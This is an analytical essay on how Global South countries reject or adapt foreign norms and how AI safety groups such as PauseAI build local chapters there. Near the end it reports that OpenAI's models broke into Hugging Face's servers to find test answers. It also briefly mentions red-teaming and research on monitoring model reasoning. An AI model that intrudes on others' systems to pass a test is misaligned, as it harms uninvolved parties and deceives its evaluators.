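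Besides the ban, Kenya charges a 50 per cent tariff on maize from the United States, Brazil and Argentina, which protects its own farmers. Zambia, whose maize is still non-GM, can sell to Kenya duty-free and has a surplus of about 1.47 million tonnes. If Zambia and Tanzania exported everything they could spare, they would almost cover Kenya's needs, but Zambia may hold grain back because of the expected El Niño. If it does, Kenyan families and livestock farmers would pay higher prices.

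Kenyan groups have adapted the precautionary norm to their own concerns. Greenpeace Africa celebrated the appeal ruling at a joint press conference with the Peasants League and the Biodiversity and Biosafety Association of Kenya (BIBA). The local groups talk as much about who controls seed as about health. Leny (2026), in *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs*, reports their argument that poor soils and too little fertiliser explain Kenya's low yields, and that patented seed would make farmers dependent on foreign companies. In November 2025 a court in Machakos struck down parts of a law that restricted farmers from sharing indigenous seed. Precaution came to Kenya as a worry about food safety, and it lasted partly because campaigners connected it to an older grievance over control of seed.

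Kenya has nonetheless approved one GM crop for commercial cultivation, cotton, which farmers grow in 30 dry counties, according to The Star's *No GMO will enter Kenya without approval, Government assures* (2026). Ruto's government still supports the technology, but a court in Kisumu has separately stopped the release of pest-resistant maize while it considers whether the Biosafety Act is constitutional, according to *GAIN Reports from December 29, 2025* (2025).

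### Nigeria's approvals

Nigeria joined the Cartagena Protocol too, but used it to approve GM crops one by one. It cleared a cowpea that resists the pod borer, an insect that can destroy most of a harvest, and then TELA maize, which resists pests and tolerates some drought. The African Agricultural Technology Foundation, a Nairobi organisation that receives money from American donors, developed both crops with Nigerian public scientists. Monsanto provided the cowpea's insect-resistance gene royalty-free, and farmers can save the seed.

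These arrangements addressed much of the complaint about corporate control, although Nigerian environmental groups still object over safety and consultation. *GAIN Reports from December 29, 2025* describes an optimistic market response to the maize and further hybrids in trials. This assessment comes from the US Department of Agriculture, which wants other countries to accept GM crops.

Nigeria's policy is the best example here of localisation. Nigeria kept the protocol's requirement to assess each product, but did not treat uncertainty as a reason to wait indefinitely. If the new varieties fail, the farmers who planted them will bear most of the losses.

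### The World Commission on Dams

Southern activists did more to create the international rules on large dams, and Southern governments rejected those rules more firmly. In India, people who faced losing their homes to dams on the Narmada river joined with foreign environmental groups to oppose a World Bank loan, and India gave up the rest of the loan in 1993. The campaign closely followed the boomerang pattern, in which local groups use foreign allies to put pressure on their own government. The dispute also persuaded the Bank that it needed some agreement with its critics.

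The World Bank and the International Union for Conservation of Nature set up the World Commission on Dams in May 1998. Kader Asmal, South Africa's water minister, chaired the commission, whose 12 members came from government, industry, universities and civil society, according to River Resource Hub's *Protecting Rivers and Rights*. One member, Medha Patkar, led the Narmada movement. The commission estimated in its final report in 2000 that dams had displaced 40 to 80 million people. It issued 26 guidelines, which included obtaining the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous people whom a dam would affect.

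The governments of India, China and Brazil opposed the guidelines. They saw the consent rule as a veto over national projects and thought their people needed the electricity and irrigation that dams would provide. Rich countries had already dammed most of their best rivers. Several governments also complained that the commission had given too little weight to official views, and India had refused to host one of its regional hearings. India and China had the engineers and money to build dams without following the commission's advice.

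Campaigners accused John Briscoe, then the Bank's senior water adviser, of instructing these governments to oppose the report. In *Overreach and Response* (2010), Briscoe ridicules the idea that China, India and Brazil were so easily influenced. He was defending himself, but it is hard to see how a Bank adviser could have dictated policy to the Chinese government.

The Bank never adopted the commission's guidelines and kept its own weaker standards. Its lending for dams rose from nothing in 1999 to a billion dollars in 2008, according to AlterNet's *How We Lost Our Best Opportunity to Ensure Safer Dams* (2010), but by then China had become the world's leading dam financier. Borrowers that disliked the Bank's conditions could turn to Chinese lenders, so a stricter Bank would probably have had less influence over what governments built. In 2011 the hydropower industry introduced its own assessment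 system, which scores projects instead of setting a minimum they must meet.

Some of the commission's ideas survived. River Resource Hub's *Governments and funders that endorse the WCD recommendations* lists China, Colombia, Nepal and Thailand among countries that have or are developing laws to share the benefits of dams with local people. River Resource Hub cautions elsewhere that someone needs to check separately whether such policies are carried out. The list also doesn't establish that the commission inspired the laws. None of them gives displaced people the power to refuse, the part of the report governments most disliked.

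### Child workers in Bangladesh

American trade unions supported Senator Harkin's 1992 proposal to ban imports made with child labour. Bangladeshi factory owners and many development groups suspected, perhaps rightly, that the ban was meant to protect American jobs as well as Bangladeshi children.

In an October 1994 press release, the garment employers blamed the bill for the dismissals of child workers, according to ShahidulNews, and a UNICEF worker confirmed that the jobs "went overnight". Child workers the reporter interviewed in Dhaka had never heard of Harkin. UNICEF later found some of the dismissed children in worse work, including stone-crushing and prostitution. *バングラデシュの児童労働問題*, a Japanese study of child labour in Bangladesh, concludes more generally that a hasty ban can push children into more dangerous jobs.

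In July 1995 the employers' association, the International Labour Organization and UNICEF signed an agreement that factories would stop using children as school places became available. The children would get three years of informal schooling and a small stipend, and the US Department of Labor paid for part of the programme. New Tactics' *Phasing Out Child Labor in the Garment Industry* reports that monitors found child workers in about 42.5 per cent of factories in 1995 and 4.5 per cent in 2000. However, the first survey came after the mass dismissals, and counts of factories do not show what happened to the children who left.

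Bangladesh therefore accepted the norm against child labour but rejected the import ban as a way of enforcing it. The agreement depended on foreign money to replace part of the children's lost income. The stipend was smaller than a factory wage, but it made the agreement something a working child's family could consider, unlike the Harkin bill.

### Uganda's anti-homosexuality laws

When Uganda came under foreign pressure to accept gay rights, its government and churches were already campaigning against them. Gay sex has been a crime there since British rule. American evangelical activists spoke in Kampala in 2009, shortly before a member of parliament proposed much harsher penalties. Supporters of the bill presented homosexuality as a Western import, even though they had Western allies themselves.

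President Yoweri Museveni of Uganda signed an anti-homosexuality law in 2014, but a court annulled it that year because parliament had lacked a quorum. In 2023 he signed another, which includes the death penalty for some acts. The World Bank (2023) said the new law "fundamentally contradicts" the Bank's values and stopped new lending to Uganda. Pulse Uganda's *World Bank ends loan freeze to Uganda* (2025) reports that Museveni repeatedly dismissed the effect of the freeze. The law was still in force when the Bank resumed lending nearly two years later, with measures to protect gay people from discrimination in its projects (Reuters, *World Bank to resume Uganda funding after halt over anti-LGBT law*, 2025).

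This conflict hurt gay Ugandans most. Rights groups reported that hundreds had suffered eviction, violence or arrest, according to Africanews' *World Bank resumes Uganda loans after anti-gay law freeze* (2025). African activists had foreseen part of this harm in 2011, when Britain threatened to cut aid over gay rights and many of them signed a statement warning that people would blame gay Africans for the lost money.

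The main concession came through a lawsuit by Ugandans. The Constitutional Court struck down provisions that restricted health care and made it a crime to rent property to gay people, but it upheld much of the Act (*World Report 2025*, 2025). The court ruled during the lending freeze, so outside pressure may have helped, but that pressure did not persuade the government or parliament to repeal the law.

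### Recurring causes of rejection

These cases are all well known because they caused trouble, so they cannot show how often Southern governments reject foreign rules. Comparing them can still show what the disputes had in common. In Kenya and Nigeria the imported rule is precaution, whereas Zambia's government rejected the American rule that GM maize was ordinary food.

| Dispute | Who bore the cost | Motive that opponents suspected | Alternative on offer | Outcome |
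|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zambia: American rule on GM maize | Hungry families, once the government refused | Markets for American companies | European precaution | Rejection that became policy |
| Kenya: precaution | Maize buyers and livestock farmers | Little, since Kenyan groups led the lawsuits | Case-by-case approval | Still in the courts |
| Nigeria: precaution | Farmers who lose crops to pests, if approval is slow | European fears, in Paarlberg's account | Case-by-case approval | Localisation |
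| Dams: consent of affected people | People who wanted power and water. Displaced people, once governments refused | Rich countries limiting their rivals | Chinese loans and weaker standards | Organised rejection, with some borrowing |
| Bangladesh: import ban | Child workers | Protection of American jobs | Schooling and gradual removal | Localisation |
| Uganda: non-discrimination | Gay Ugandans, once the government refused | Western interference | "Traditional values", with American allies | Organised rejection |

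1. The cost falls on poor people. This was the strongest objection to the Harkin bill, and dam-building governments made much of it. But hungry Zambians and displaced Indians paid for their own governments' refusals, which went ahead anyway. The cost to poor people seems to count when somebody powerful has a reason to raise it, as Bangladeshi factory owners did.

2. The rule looks like protectionism. Often it partly was. American unions had an interest in the Harkin bill, just as South African grain exporters now have one in ending Kenya's ban. Campaigners cannot remove this suspicion by being sincere, because their allies may have other motives. They can reduce it by choosing a rule that costs their own countries something too. The same suspicion lies behind the charge that slowing AI would protect companies that are already ahead.

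3. No local sponsor has enough power. Patkar had a mass movement but no ministry on her side, and gay Ugandans had few friends in parliament. The precautionary norm did better in Africa because environment officials had helped to write the protocol and Kenyan farmers' groups could go to court. An AI rule would need a similar sponsor, and a ministry whose main task is attracting technology companies may not want the job.

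4. Someone else offers an alternative. Zambia could appeal to European precaution, dam builders could borrow from China and Ugandan politicians had foreign allies of their own. Bangladesh had no comparable way out, since the United States bought most of its garments, and it reached a compromise within three years of the bill. Dependence on one buyer gave the Americans leverage, though it also gave employers a reason to dismiss children before anyone had prepared school places.

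The last cause may matter most for AI, because governments can already choose between American and Chinese models. If campaigners persuaded only American companies to accept outside testing, and the tests delayed their models or raised prices, a ministry in Lusaka or Dhaka could switch to a Chinese model that anyone can download. Independent testing would need to cover models from both countries, or the strictest supplier would lose customers much as the World Bank did.

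## How does the AI safety movement recruit local chapters?

In the disputes over crops, dams and child labour, a rule from abroad usually did better when someone influential in the country wanted it. The AI safety movement looks for such people by setting up national protest groups, training students and young researchers, and collecting signatures from well-known people and organisations. Protest groups need their recruits' evenings and weekends, trainers hope their students will spend their careers on AI safety, and signatories only have to lend their names.

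### PauseAI's federation

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. He recruited the first members through a server on the chat platform Discord and held weekly calls with them. They first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Volunteers in other countries then began handing out leaflets, writing to politicians and starting their own groups. By mid-2026 PauseAI had more than 15 national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It had run on less than $600,000 in total.

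PauseAI's main demand is a pause on the development of advanced general-purpose AI, eventually under a binding treaty. Its leaders think other groups have already given politicians good arguments for controls, but that politicians don't act because no organised voters are watching them. They often cite Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, who agreed with them at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

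Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, who used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers. A fund manager will keep most of his clients if he loses money when everyone else does, but not if he loses it alone. Politicians who speak up early about AI likewise risk being wrong alone, and a visible movement reduces that risk. This is close to Granovetter's idea of thresholds.

One politician's remark is weak evidence for the theory, and a request for more public support can be a polite refusal. The theory also fits the European Union better than Kenya. The European Parliament helps write rules that American companies must follow to sell to about 450 million people. Kenya's parliament has no comparable leverage, so organised Kenyan voters might persuade their government to sign an international call but could not bring about a pause by themselves.

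PauseAI recruits mostly through people its volunteers already know. Its leaders cite the sociologist Doug McAdam, who studied Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to know other participants. In Germany, a full-time volunteer travels to a new city, helps a local organiser hand out flyers and hold a first event, and then brings the group into a monthly call. The national chapter tries to make sure the group can survive if its founder leaves.

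In a guide for organisers, PauseAI tells them to start with friends and colleagues and then approach climate groups, trade unions and university lecturers. Organisers can change how they describe the problem, for example by talking to a union about automation, but the solution in the sample pitch is always a global moratorium. Most of the guide's examples involve American congressional offices, so an organiser in Lagos has to work out the local equivalent.

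PauseAI also trains organisers at conferences called PauseCon, first held in June 2025. A later one in Brussels drew about eighty people from fifteen countries, and within weeks some attendees had founded a Belgian chapter. Others started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk.

Until the end of 2025, about twenty people shared the leadership of PauseAI, and different members of the group attended each meeting. A small paid team then took over and wrote a charter. Every chapter adopts the same mission statement, values, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. Chapters can add to these documents but not contradict them, and the global team can withdraw a chapter's licence to use the PauseAI name. The team also wants control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, but it had not finished arranging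 this by mid-2026. Local groups pass regional press requests to their national chapter, which forwards the important ones to the global communications director.

PauseAI US, the best-known national group, is largely outside this system. It is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach, although PauseAI lists Holly Elmore, the US group's director, among the heads of national chapters.

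### The Kenyan and Nigerian chapters

PauseAI held protests in the Global South before it had lasting groups there. Its coordinated protests in May 2024 covered thirteen countries, including Brazil, and its protests in February 2025, before the Paris AI summit, added Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Yet of the twelve countries on its published list of chapter heads, only Kenya and Nigeria are in the Global South. Chapters are harder to start than protests because they need at least one person who will keep going for years.

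Seth Momanyi directs Pause AI Kenya, which started in February 2025. In an appeal on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, the chapter said it had raised just over €5,000 from volunteers and the global organisation. A volunteer had donated 122 square metres of office space in Nairobi, and the chapter wanted money for desks, an internet connection and a printer. The office would have room for ten volunteers, who would translate campaign material into Swahili and run workshops at universities.

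Momanyi also wrote that donations support lobbying for AI regulation. The appeal mentions no meeting with a Kenyan official, so the lobbying was probably still mostly an aim. The appeal originally called the office Africa's first AI safety hub. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, an American training programme for AI safety researchers, asked whether the Equiano Institute was earlier, and Momanyi narrowed the claim to Kenya. Even that was doubtful, because the ILINA Program was already studying AI risk in Nairobi.

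Everything the Kenyan chapter had raised would have covered less than three weeks of the British chapter's costs, which Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, puts at about £100,000 a year. For 2026, PauseAI wanted to raise €21,000 for volunteer stipends, enough to pay ten people €175 a month for a year. These stipends might help to close the gap, since €175 buys much more of someone's time in Nairobi than in Paris.

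Protest is also more dangerous in Kenya, where police killed dozens of people during anti-government demonstrations in 2024 and 2025. Kenyan volunteers may have good reasons to prefer translating leaflets or speaking at universities, activities that make a movement less visible to politicians than marches do.

Khadija Sabiu leads PauseAI's Nigerian chapter. The chapter's budget does not appear to be public. Nigerians took part in PauseAI's largest campaign aimed at governments, which concerned a summit in Delhi.

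### Emails before the Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. Twelve PauseAI chapters asked people to sign a petition and email the officials and politicians who influenced their country's position. An online tool asked each sender a few questions and drafted a message, which they sent from a personal account. The process took about a minute. By PauseAI's count, people in 14 countries sent thousands of emails.

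PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* names the 14 countries. Eleven are European: Britain, France, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Romania, Serbia, Czechia, Slovakia and Germany, whose page was still under construction. The others are Australia, Canada and Nigeria. No Asian country, including India, is on the list. PauseAI acknowledged in mid-2026 that it had contacts in Asia but no organised presence there.

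The pressure therefore came mainly from Europeans, who wrote to their own governments about a meeting in India. This nearly reverses the boomerang pattern. No Indian group had to ask for the campaign, and Indians who wanted to join could sign the petition but had no tool for writing to Indian politicians.

The campaign still made sense as lobbying, since European governments sent delegations to Delhi and European voters have every right to tell them what to say. The problem is presenting the result as world opinion. PauseAI planned to publish how many people and countries had taken part, and called the emails a sign of an "organized, international constituency". The participants did come from several countries, but most lived in Europe.

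The campaign's demands were also milder than the organisation's name suggests. PauseAI asked for independent safety evaluations before deployment, international oversight with enforcement powers, and binding commitments by governments. None of these would by itself stop development, so a Nigerian official could have agreed to the requests in the emails without having any view on a pause.

### After October 2026

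In mid-2026 PauseAI warned that its money would run out in October. It estimated that $300,000 a year would keep the executive team and two conferences going, and that about $1 million would pay for regional organisers and new chapters in Asia. Under the federal structure, national chapters become separate legal entities and raise their own money. Miller wrote that global funding for his British chapter would stop at the end of June.

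PauseAI was still active after October. On 21 November, about 1,000 people came to its rally for a moratorium (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). That was roughly three times the turnout at a London march in February, which PauseAI (2026) had called the largest AI safety protest so far. Events between the two had helped turnout. In September, campaigners gathered outside Downing Street after an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent (IBTimes UK, 2026, *'10% Chance of Extinction': AI Protesters Take Scientists' Warning to Downing Street*).

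A well-attended rally is poor evidence about an organisation's finances, because volunteers do most of the work. Some chapters could survive without the global office. PauseAI France, for example, has more than a hundred paying members and its own payroll. The Kenyan chapter has neither, as far as its appeal shows, and some of its small budget came from the global organisation. If PauseAI had to cut central spending, a chapter like Kenya's would probably suffer sooner than those that draw the biggest crowds.

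### Training groups

Training groups look for people who might work on AI safety professionally. The largest in Latin America is probably the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which has a couple of hundred members. Its founders, Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo, built it around the University of Buenos Aires. A student might begin with an introductory course that BAISH runs with BlueDot, a British non-profit, and then join weekly workshops where members replicate experiments from recent safety papers. The most committed can apply for a six-month scholarship with a mentor and a stipend.

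BAISH members have published work on whether people can monitor an AI model's written reasoning, and on having AI systems debate each other so that a human can judge their answers. Much of this work comes from weekend hackathons. Latin America has no university laboratory devoted to this research, so a student who wants a career in it usually has to leave the region or work remotely for a foreign employer.

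AI Safety Hub Nigeria's *Building Africa's Pipeline Into Global AI Safety* describes a similar path. The group, which began in 2025, offers a free four-week online course to students and people early in their careers. It trains student leaders to run campus groups, and plans to do so at four to six universities in the first year. It then coaches people one to one on applications to foreign programmes, including MATS and the fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic. It also hopes to bring technical bootcamps to Nigeria so that people can attend without travelling abroad.

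A course on AI governance run under another name, AI Safety Nigeria, brings together researchers, officials and professionals. One person involved also holds an appointment with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, and uses it to raise catastrophic risk in meetings between governments. This contact with officials is more direct than any the Kenyan protest chapter has described, but it depends on one person's appointment.

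AI Safety South Africa, which began as a Cape Town group, recruits through courses and gives people a place to work on research together. Kenya's ILINA Program, led by the Kenyan legal scholar Cecil Abungu, is closer to a research institute. Its researchers write about how African and other developing countries should respond to catastrophic AI risk. One of them, Sumaya Nur Adan, went on to work with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

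People disagree about whether these moves abroad are a success. A Nigerian graduate who joins a laboratory in California may improve the safety of a model that Nigerians use, and may know whom to contact when it fails in Hausa. But a ministry in Abuja that needs an adviser gets little from a graduate who has left. The training groups mostly measure the researchers they produce, which is what the field needs. Governments would need some of these people to stay or return, but few jobs at home would let them do so.

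### Why some groups closed

Two of the best-known Latin American programmes, Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship, have closed. Brazilians founded Condor Camp to introduce talented students to work on global catastrophic risks. One of its founders, Renan Araujo, later worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. The AI Futures Fellowship was based at ITAM, a private university in Mexico City.

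Funding is the most likely common weakness. Coefficient Giving, an American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has been the main funder of AI safety training in Latin America, with grants totaling roughly $800,000. That is more than PauseAI spent worldwide in three years, but a handful of grants from one foundation can end quickly. Projects across the region lost their funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder was a major donor to effective altruism, the movement from which much AI safety funding comes. Dependence on American donors also raises doubts about whose agenda a group serves.

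Northern groups also fail for lack of money. Arkose, which tried to interest experienced machine-learning professionals in safety research, held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78 per cent said the first call had sped up their involvement. It still ran out of money and closed, after applying to all the major funders in its area.

Southern groups have fewer ways to recover when a founder leaves or a project closes. The oldest current efforts in Latin America date only from 2022, so few senior people can take over, and no university department has taken on the work. Brazil's and Argentina's national science councils fund AI research but have no separate budget for AI safety. A Northern researcher whose project closes can often find another job in the field nearby, whereas one in Mexico City may have to leave the field or the country.

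### Signatures for red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* recruits supporters, who need no training, and does not set up chapters. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people backed it at the time, according to CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. It now has the support of more than 300 people and more than 90 organisations. Anyone "of significant standing or achievement" can fill in a form, and the organisers review each submission before publishing the person's name.

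The campaign does not break down its signatories by region, but its website features 65 people, including its two lead organisers, and lists the organisations. The table sorts the people by where they work or held office, and counts only organisations whose home country is clear.

| Region | Featured people | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | At least 5 |
| Latin America | 3 | At least 3 |
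| South and Southeast Asia | 1 | At least 8 |
| China | 4 | At least 4 |
| Caribbean and Pacific islands | 0 | None evident |
| Europe, North America and other rich economies | 54 | Most of the rest |

The three Latin Americans are former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, former Peruvian president Francisco Sagasti and former Argentine minister Gustavo Béliz. Two of the three Africans are Nigerian. The full group of 300 signatories may be more varied than the 65, because the website gives most space to Nobel laureates and famous scientists, many of whom work at American universities. The organisations are more varied, though most are still Northern.

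China's presence is more surprising. Three of the four people are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the organisations include Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. PauseAI has nothing comparable in China, where a foreign protest movement would struggle to open a chapter, though scientists can sign a text that asks governments to agree on limits.

Hardly any of the Southern organisations began as AI safety groups, though AI Safety Vietnam did. The rest include a Bangladeshi network of community radio groups, a Nepali organisation that protects children online, a Colombian journalism foundation and Gambia Participates, which works on democracy and corruption. The call for a moratorium that Media Rights Agenda joined in October 2026 similarly attracted rights groups. Recruiting existing organisations is faster than founding chapters, and it brings in people whom local officials may already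 know.

Signing commits an organisation to very little, however, because the campaign does not endorse any specific red line. The Nepali group could sign because it wants a ban on AI-generated sexual images of children, and a Chinese laboratory could sign because it fears self-copying systems. Both can support red lines in general without establishing whether they agree on specific ones.

The organisers have tried to narrow this down. In the six months after the launch, they held six workshops in five countries, including one in Singapore and one in Delhi during the summit. Officials from Brazil, India and Singapore attended some of them. The campaign reports contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but its list of participating governments includes none from Africa.

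According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the same six dangers came up independently at every workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The workshops were less independent than this suggests, because one campaign convened them all and the participants had presumably read its examples, which mention nearly all of these dangers. A list from a meeting that African or Caribbean governments had called themselves would be stronger evidence.

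The campaign hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines in Delhi, define them further at the UN talks in Geneva in July, and begin negotiating a treaty by the end of 2026. By early December, governments had not agreed on any red lines.

### Who decides the message

PauseAI tightly controls its message because its leaders fear that the public will mistake them for opponents of all technology, or that a violent group will use their name. In a discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI's appeal for funding, one commenter also warned that inexperienced campaigners may build political pressure and then lose control of it to more skilled operators. The commenter's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created to restrain the railways and which the railways may have ended up using against competitors.

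London provides a milder example of how allies' demands can change. PauseAI organised the February march with Pull the Plug and other groups that cared more about present harms. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* reported that Fournes told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything," but argued that they had all concluded that AI should slow down. On 5 December Pull the Plug marched again, this time with Extinction Rebellion. Mills describes that protest as partly about the environmental effects of data centres.

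Control over chapters has a drawback in places where the movement is new. Acharya found that foreign norms take root when credible local people borrow and change them. The landmine campaign managed without a revocable licence because all its national groups wanted the same complete ban. A pause on AI is much more contentious. Suppose a Kenyan chapter decided that Kenya should demand testing of foreign models but oppose a pause, because local firms wanted better models. The charter would let the chapter add the first demand, but the second position would contradict the shared one, and the chapter could lose the right to use the name.

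PauseAI allows considerable variation below that level. In 2026 its chapters ran a campaign about jobs, meant to lead people from worrying about work to worrying about catastrophe. The French chapter held three demonstrations and collected more than seventy testimonies for it. It also designed a campaign around the G7 summit that other chapters could reuse. Ideas do travel from chapters to the centre, then, but these came from a chapter with paid staff. The Kenyan plan, at least on paper, was to translate existing material, which Merry would call copying rather than merging.

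Training groups have more freedom because nobody licenses them. AI Safety Hub Nigeria introduces AI safety through loan decisions by financial apps, medical software trained on non-African patients, and moderators who don't understand Nigerian languages. Its course then covers the technical problem of making advanced AI follow human intentions. The local examples are likely to mean more to a student in Ibadan than a story about superintelligence, but the reading lists and the jobs after the course still come largely from abroad.

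A Brazilian project changed the content as well. Researchers at a centre in the Federal University of Goiás, who did not belong to any chapter, adapted red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. They wrote tests in Portuguese and English about different minority groups and found that how often a model refused harmful requests could change sharply depending only on which group the requests targeted. Developers elsewhere can use that result. Brazilians call this kind of borrowing *antropofagia*, a word modernist writers of the 1920s used for devouring foreign culture and making something of their own from it.

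## Who counts as a legitimate local voice on AI risk?

The Goiás researchers know a good deal about how language models treat Brazilian minorities, and an official in Brasília would be wise to listen to them about it, but nobody chose them to speak for Brazil. Most groups that work on AI risk in the Global South similarly have one good reason to be heard but lack another. A research institute may have excellent evidence but no members. Pause AI Kenya has a Kenyan director and Kenyan volunteers, but its main demand comes from a charter it cannot contradict.

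Officials and journalists would therefore learn more by checking five things separately than by asking whether a group is "really local".

| What to check | Evidence | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the agenda | Local members wrote the demands, or changed them | A group may freely adopt a demand that began abroad |
| Who pays | Published grants, and cases where the group disagreed with a funder | Many rights groups in poor countries have no domestic donors |
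| Whom the group represents | Members, elections, regular consultation | A group with few members may still describe a community's problems accurately |
| What it knows | Research, casework, tests of AI systems | Knowledge of fraud is not knowledge of loss of control |
| Whether officials consult it | Committee seats, evidence that appears in policy | Governments tend to invite critics they find comfortable |

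Hardly any of these groups can claim to represent people as an elected politician does. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), the political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that somebody makes and an audience accepts or rejects. This account fits campaigners fairly well, but it leaves open which audience counts. Donors and foreign journalists may accept a Nairobi group as the voice of Kenya long before most Kenyans have heard of it.

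### Foreign money

AI safety groups in Latin America receive money from foreign funders, including Coefficient Giving, Manifund, the Centre for Effective Altruism and related funds. This gives universities and think tanks in the region a reason to avoid close ties with these groups, since they don't want to look like an extension of an American movement.

Still, foreign money alone can't disqualify a group, or very few would be left. Chile's national AI centre coordinates LatamGPT, an open language model that its supporters present as a step towards technological independence, even though Amazon's cloud division is one of its backers. People don't generally take Amazon's backing as a sign that Latin Americans don't want their own model.

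A better test is which work goes unfunded. In an interview for *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, part of a survey by the international civil society alliance CIVICUS, Disha Verma of the policy group Tech Global Institute said that funders inside and outside India pay well for work on AI safety institutes, red lines and regulation. But she said that people who argue that India may not need AI in policing or welfare at all find that "there is no money for that research."

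Verma is one interviewee, and she has a stake in the kind of research she says goes unfunded. But if she is right, a funder can shape the local debate without telling grantees what to say, because groups that want less AI close and visiting officials meet only the surviving groups, which want safer AI. Verma counts safety institutes and red lines among the work that governments and industry like, which is awkward for the safety movement.

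Governments also use foreign funding as an excuse to dismiss critics. In 2014 India's Intelligence Bureau blamed foreign-funded campaigns against nuclear power, coal and GM crops for slowing economic growth, and the next year the government cancelled Greenpeace India's licence to receive foreign donations. In July 2024 Kenya's government accused the Ford Foundation of financing anti-government protests, which the foundation denied. Officials can make this accusation whether or not the funder influenced anything. Verma adds that Indians take pride in their national AI programme, so people who question it risk looking "anti-national". A group with several funders and a record of disagreeing with at least one of them has a better defence than a group that only insists on its independence.

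### Who can afford to turn up

Of the organisations that answered the CIVICUS survey, 17 per cent try to influence how companies and governments develop, use or regulate AI. About a third would like to, and nearly half do no such advocacy. The question covered every kind of AI, including police cameras and welfare software, so the share that lobbies on frontier models is presumably much smaller.

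The reasons are mostly practical. A Ugandan organisation told CIVICUS that it lacked the expertise and money to attend forums on AI rules. A Nigerian respondent said the country had too few specialists who could audit a company's system, so campaigners could not challenge it credibly. Secrecy makes this worse. Among the respondents, 45 per cent cited users, such as government agencies, not disclosing when and how they deploy AI, and 38 per cent cited developers not explaining how their systems work. Several organisations in Argentina got no answers to their freedom of information requests about a new government unit that uses AI for security.

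Travel costs and visa rules then exclude some of those who remain. Remote participation helps less than organisers may think, because a South Sudanese group may lack a good enough connection to follow a video call, and a Jordanian group may lack staff who can argue in English. One respondent in Afghanistan avoids direct advocacy on AI because of restrictions and security concerns.

To speak for the South at international meetings, people usually need a grant, a passport that gets them a visa, good English and a government that tolerates them. These requirements don't make their arguments wrong, but they do mean that even forty Southern delegates at a summit may be a rather narrow group.

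### The charge of distraction

Many critics say that warnings about extinction are a foreign agenda that diverts attention from people AI already harms. This criticism dates back to the first AI summit, in November 2023, when Britain invited governments and companies to discuss frontier AI. Civil society participants called for rules on well-established harms, such as software that sets workers' pay or decides who gets benefits, in a statement the AI Now Institute published as *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*.

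Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist, and the philosopher Émile Torres make the most ambitious version of the critique in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence grew out of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. In their account, people from the same circles build the systems, warn that the systems may destroy humanity, and present themselves as the only ones who can prevent it.

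Gebru and Torres's historical argument explains why many people distrust the messengers, but the origins of an idea cannot show that it is false. Their engineering argument seems to me a stronger challenge to the safety movement's programme. They argue that a developer cannot properly test a system built to do anything, because nobody has specified what it is for. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what will cross it. If they are right, independent testing of frontier models offers less protection than its supporters expect, and governments should instead ask companies for narrower systems, which is a stricter demand than most safety campaigners make.

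Richard Seymour (2026), a Northern Irish writer, concentrates on motive in *The extinction pitch*, written for the website Africa Is a Country. He borrows Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. His examples are Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning about superintelligence, and Evan Hubinger, who stayed and backed him up. Seymour thinks both men are sincere, but he notes that such claims have not hurt Anthropic's valuation, which he gives as $965 billion, and that the companies use the danger to justify building the technology before somebody worse does.

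He also denies that a language model has goals of its own, any more than a thermostat does. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to a test. He concludes that nothing "went rogue", because OpenAI had relaxed the models' restrictions and given them hacking software.

This is a fair description of OpenAI's carelessness, but a weak argument against taking the risk seriously. A thermostat has no inner life and can still burn down a house if someone wires it badly. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and its engineers had to clean up the intrusion whether or not the models "wanted" anything. The commercial motive doesn't settle the matter, because a company can profit from a true warning. Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) gives the reply in its title. The group,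 an American digital rights organisation that has long campaigned against AI in surveillance and warfare, wants strict regulation because it doesn't trust the industry.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias or disinformation. This is good evidence about news readers in two rich countries, but it doesn't cover ministers with little time for AI or foundations with fixed budgets, and Verma's complaint was about budgets.

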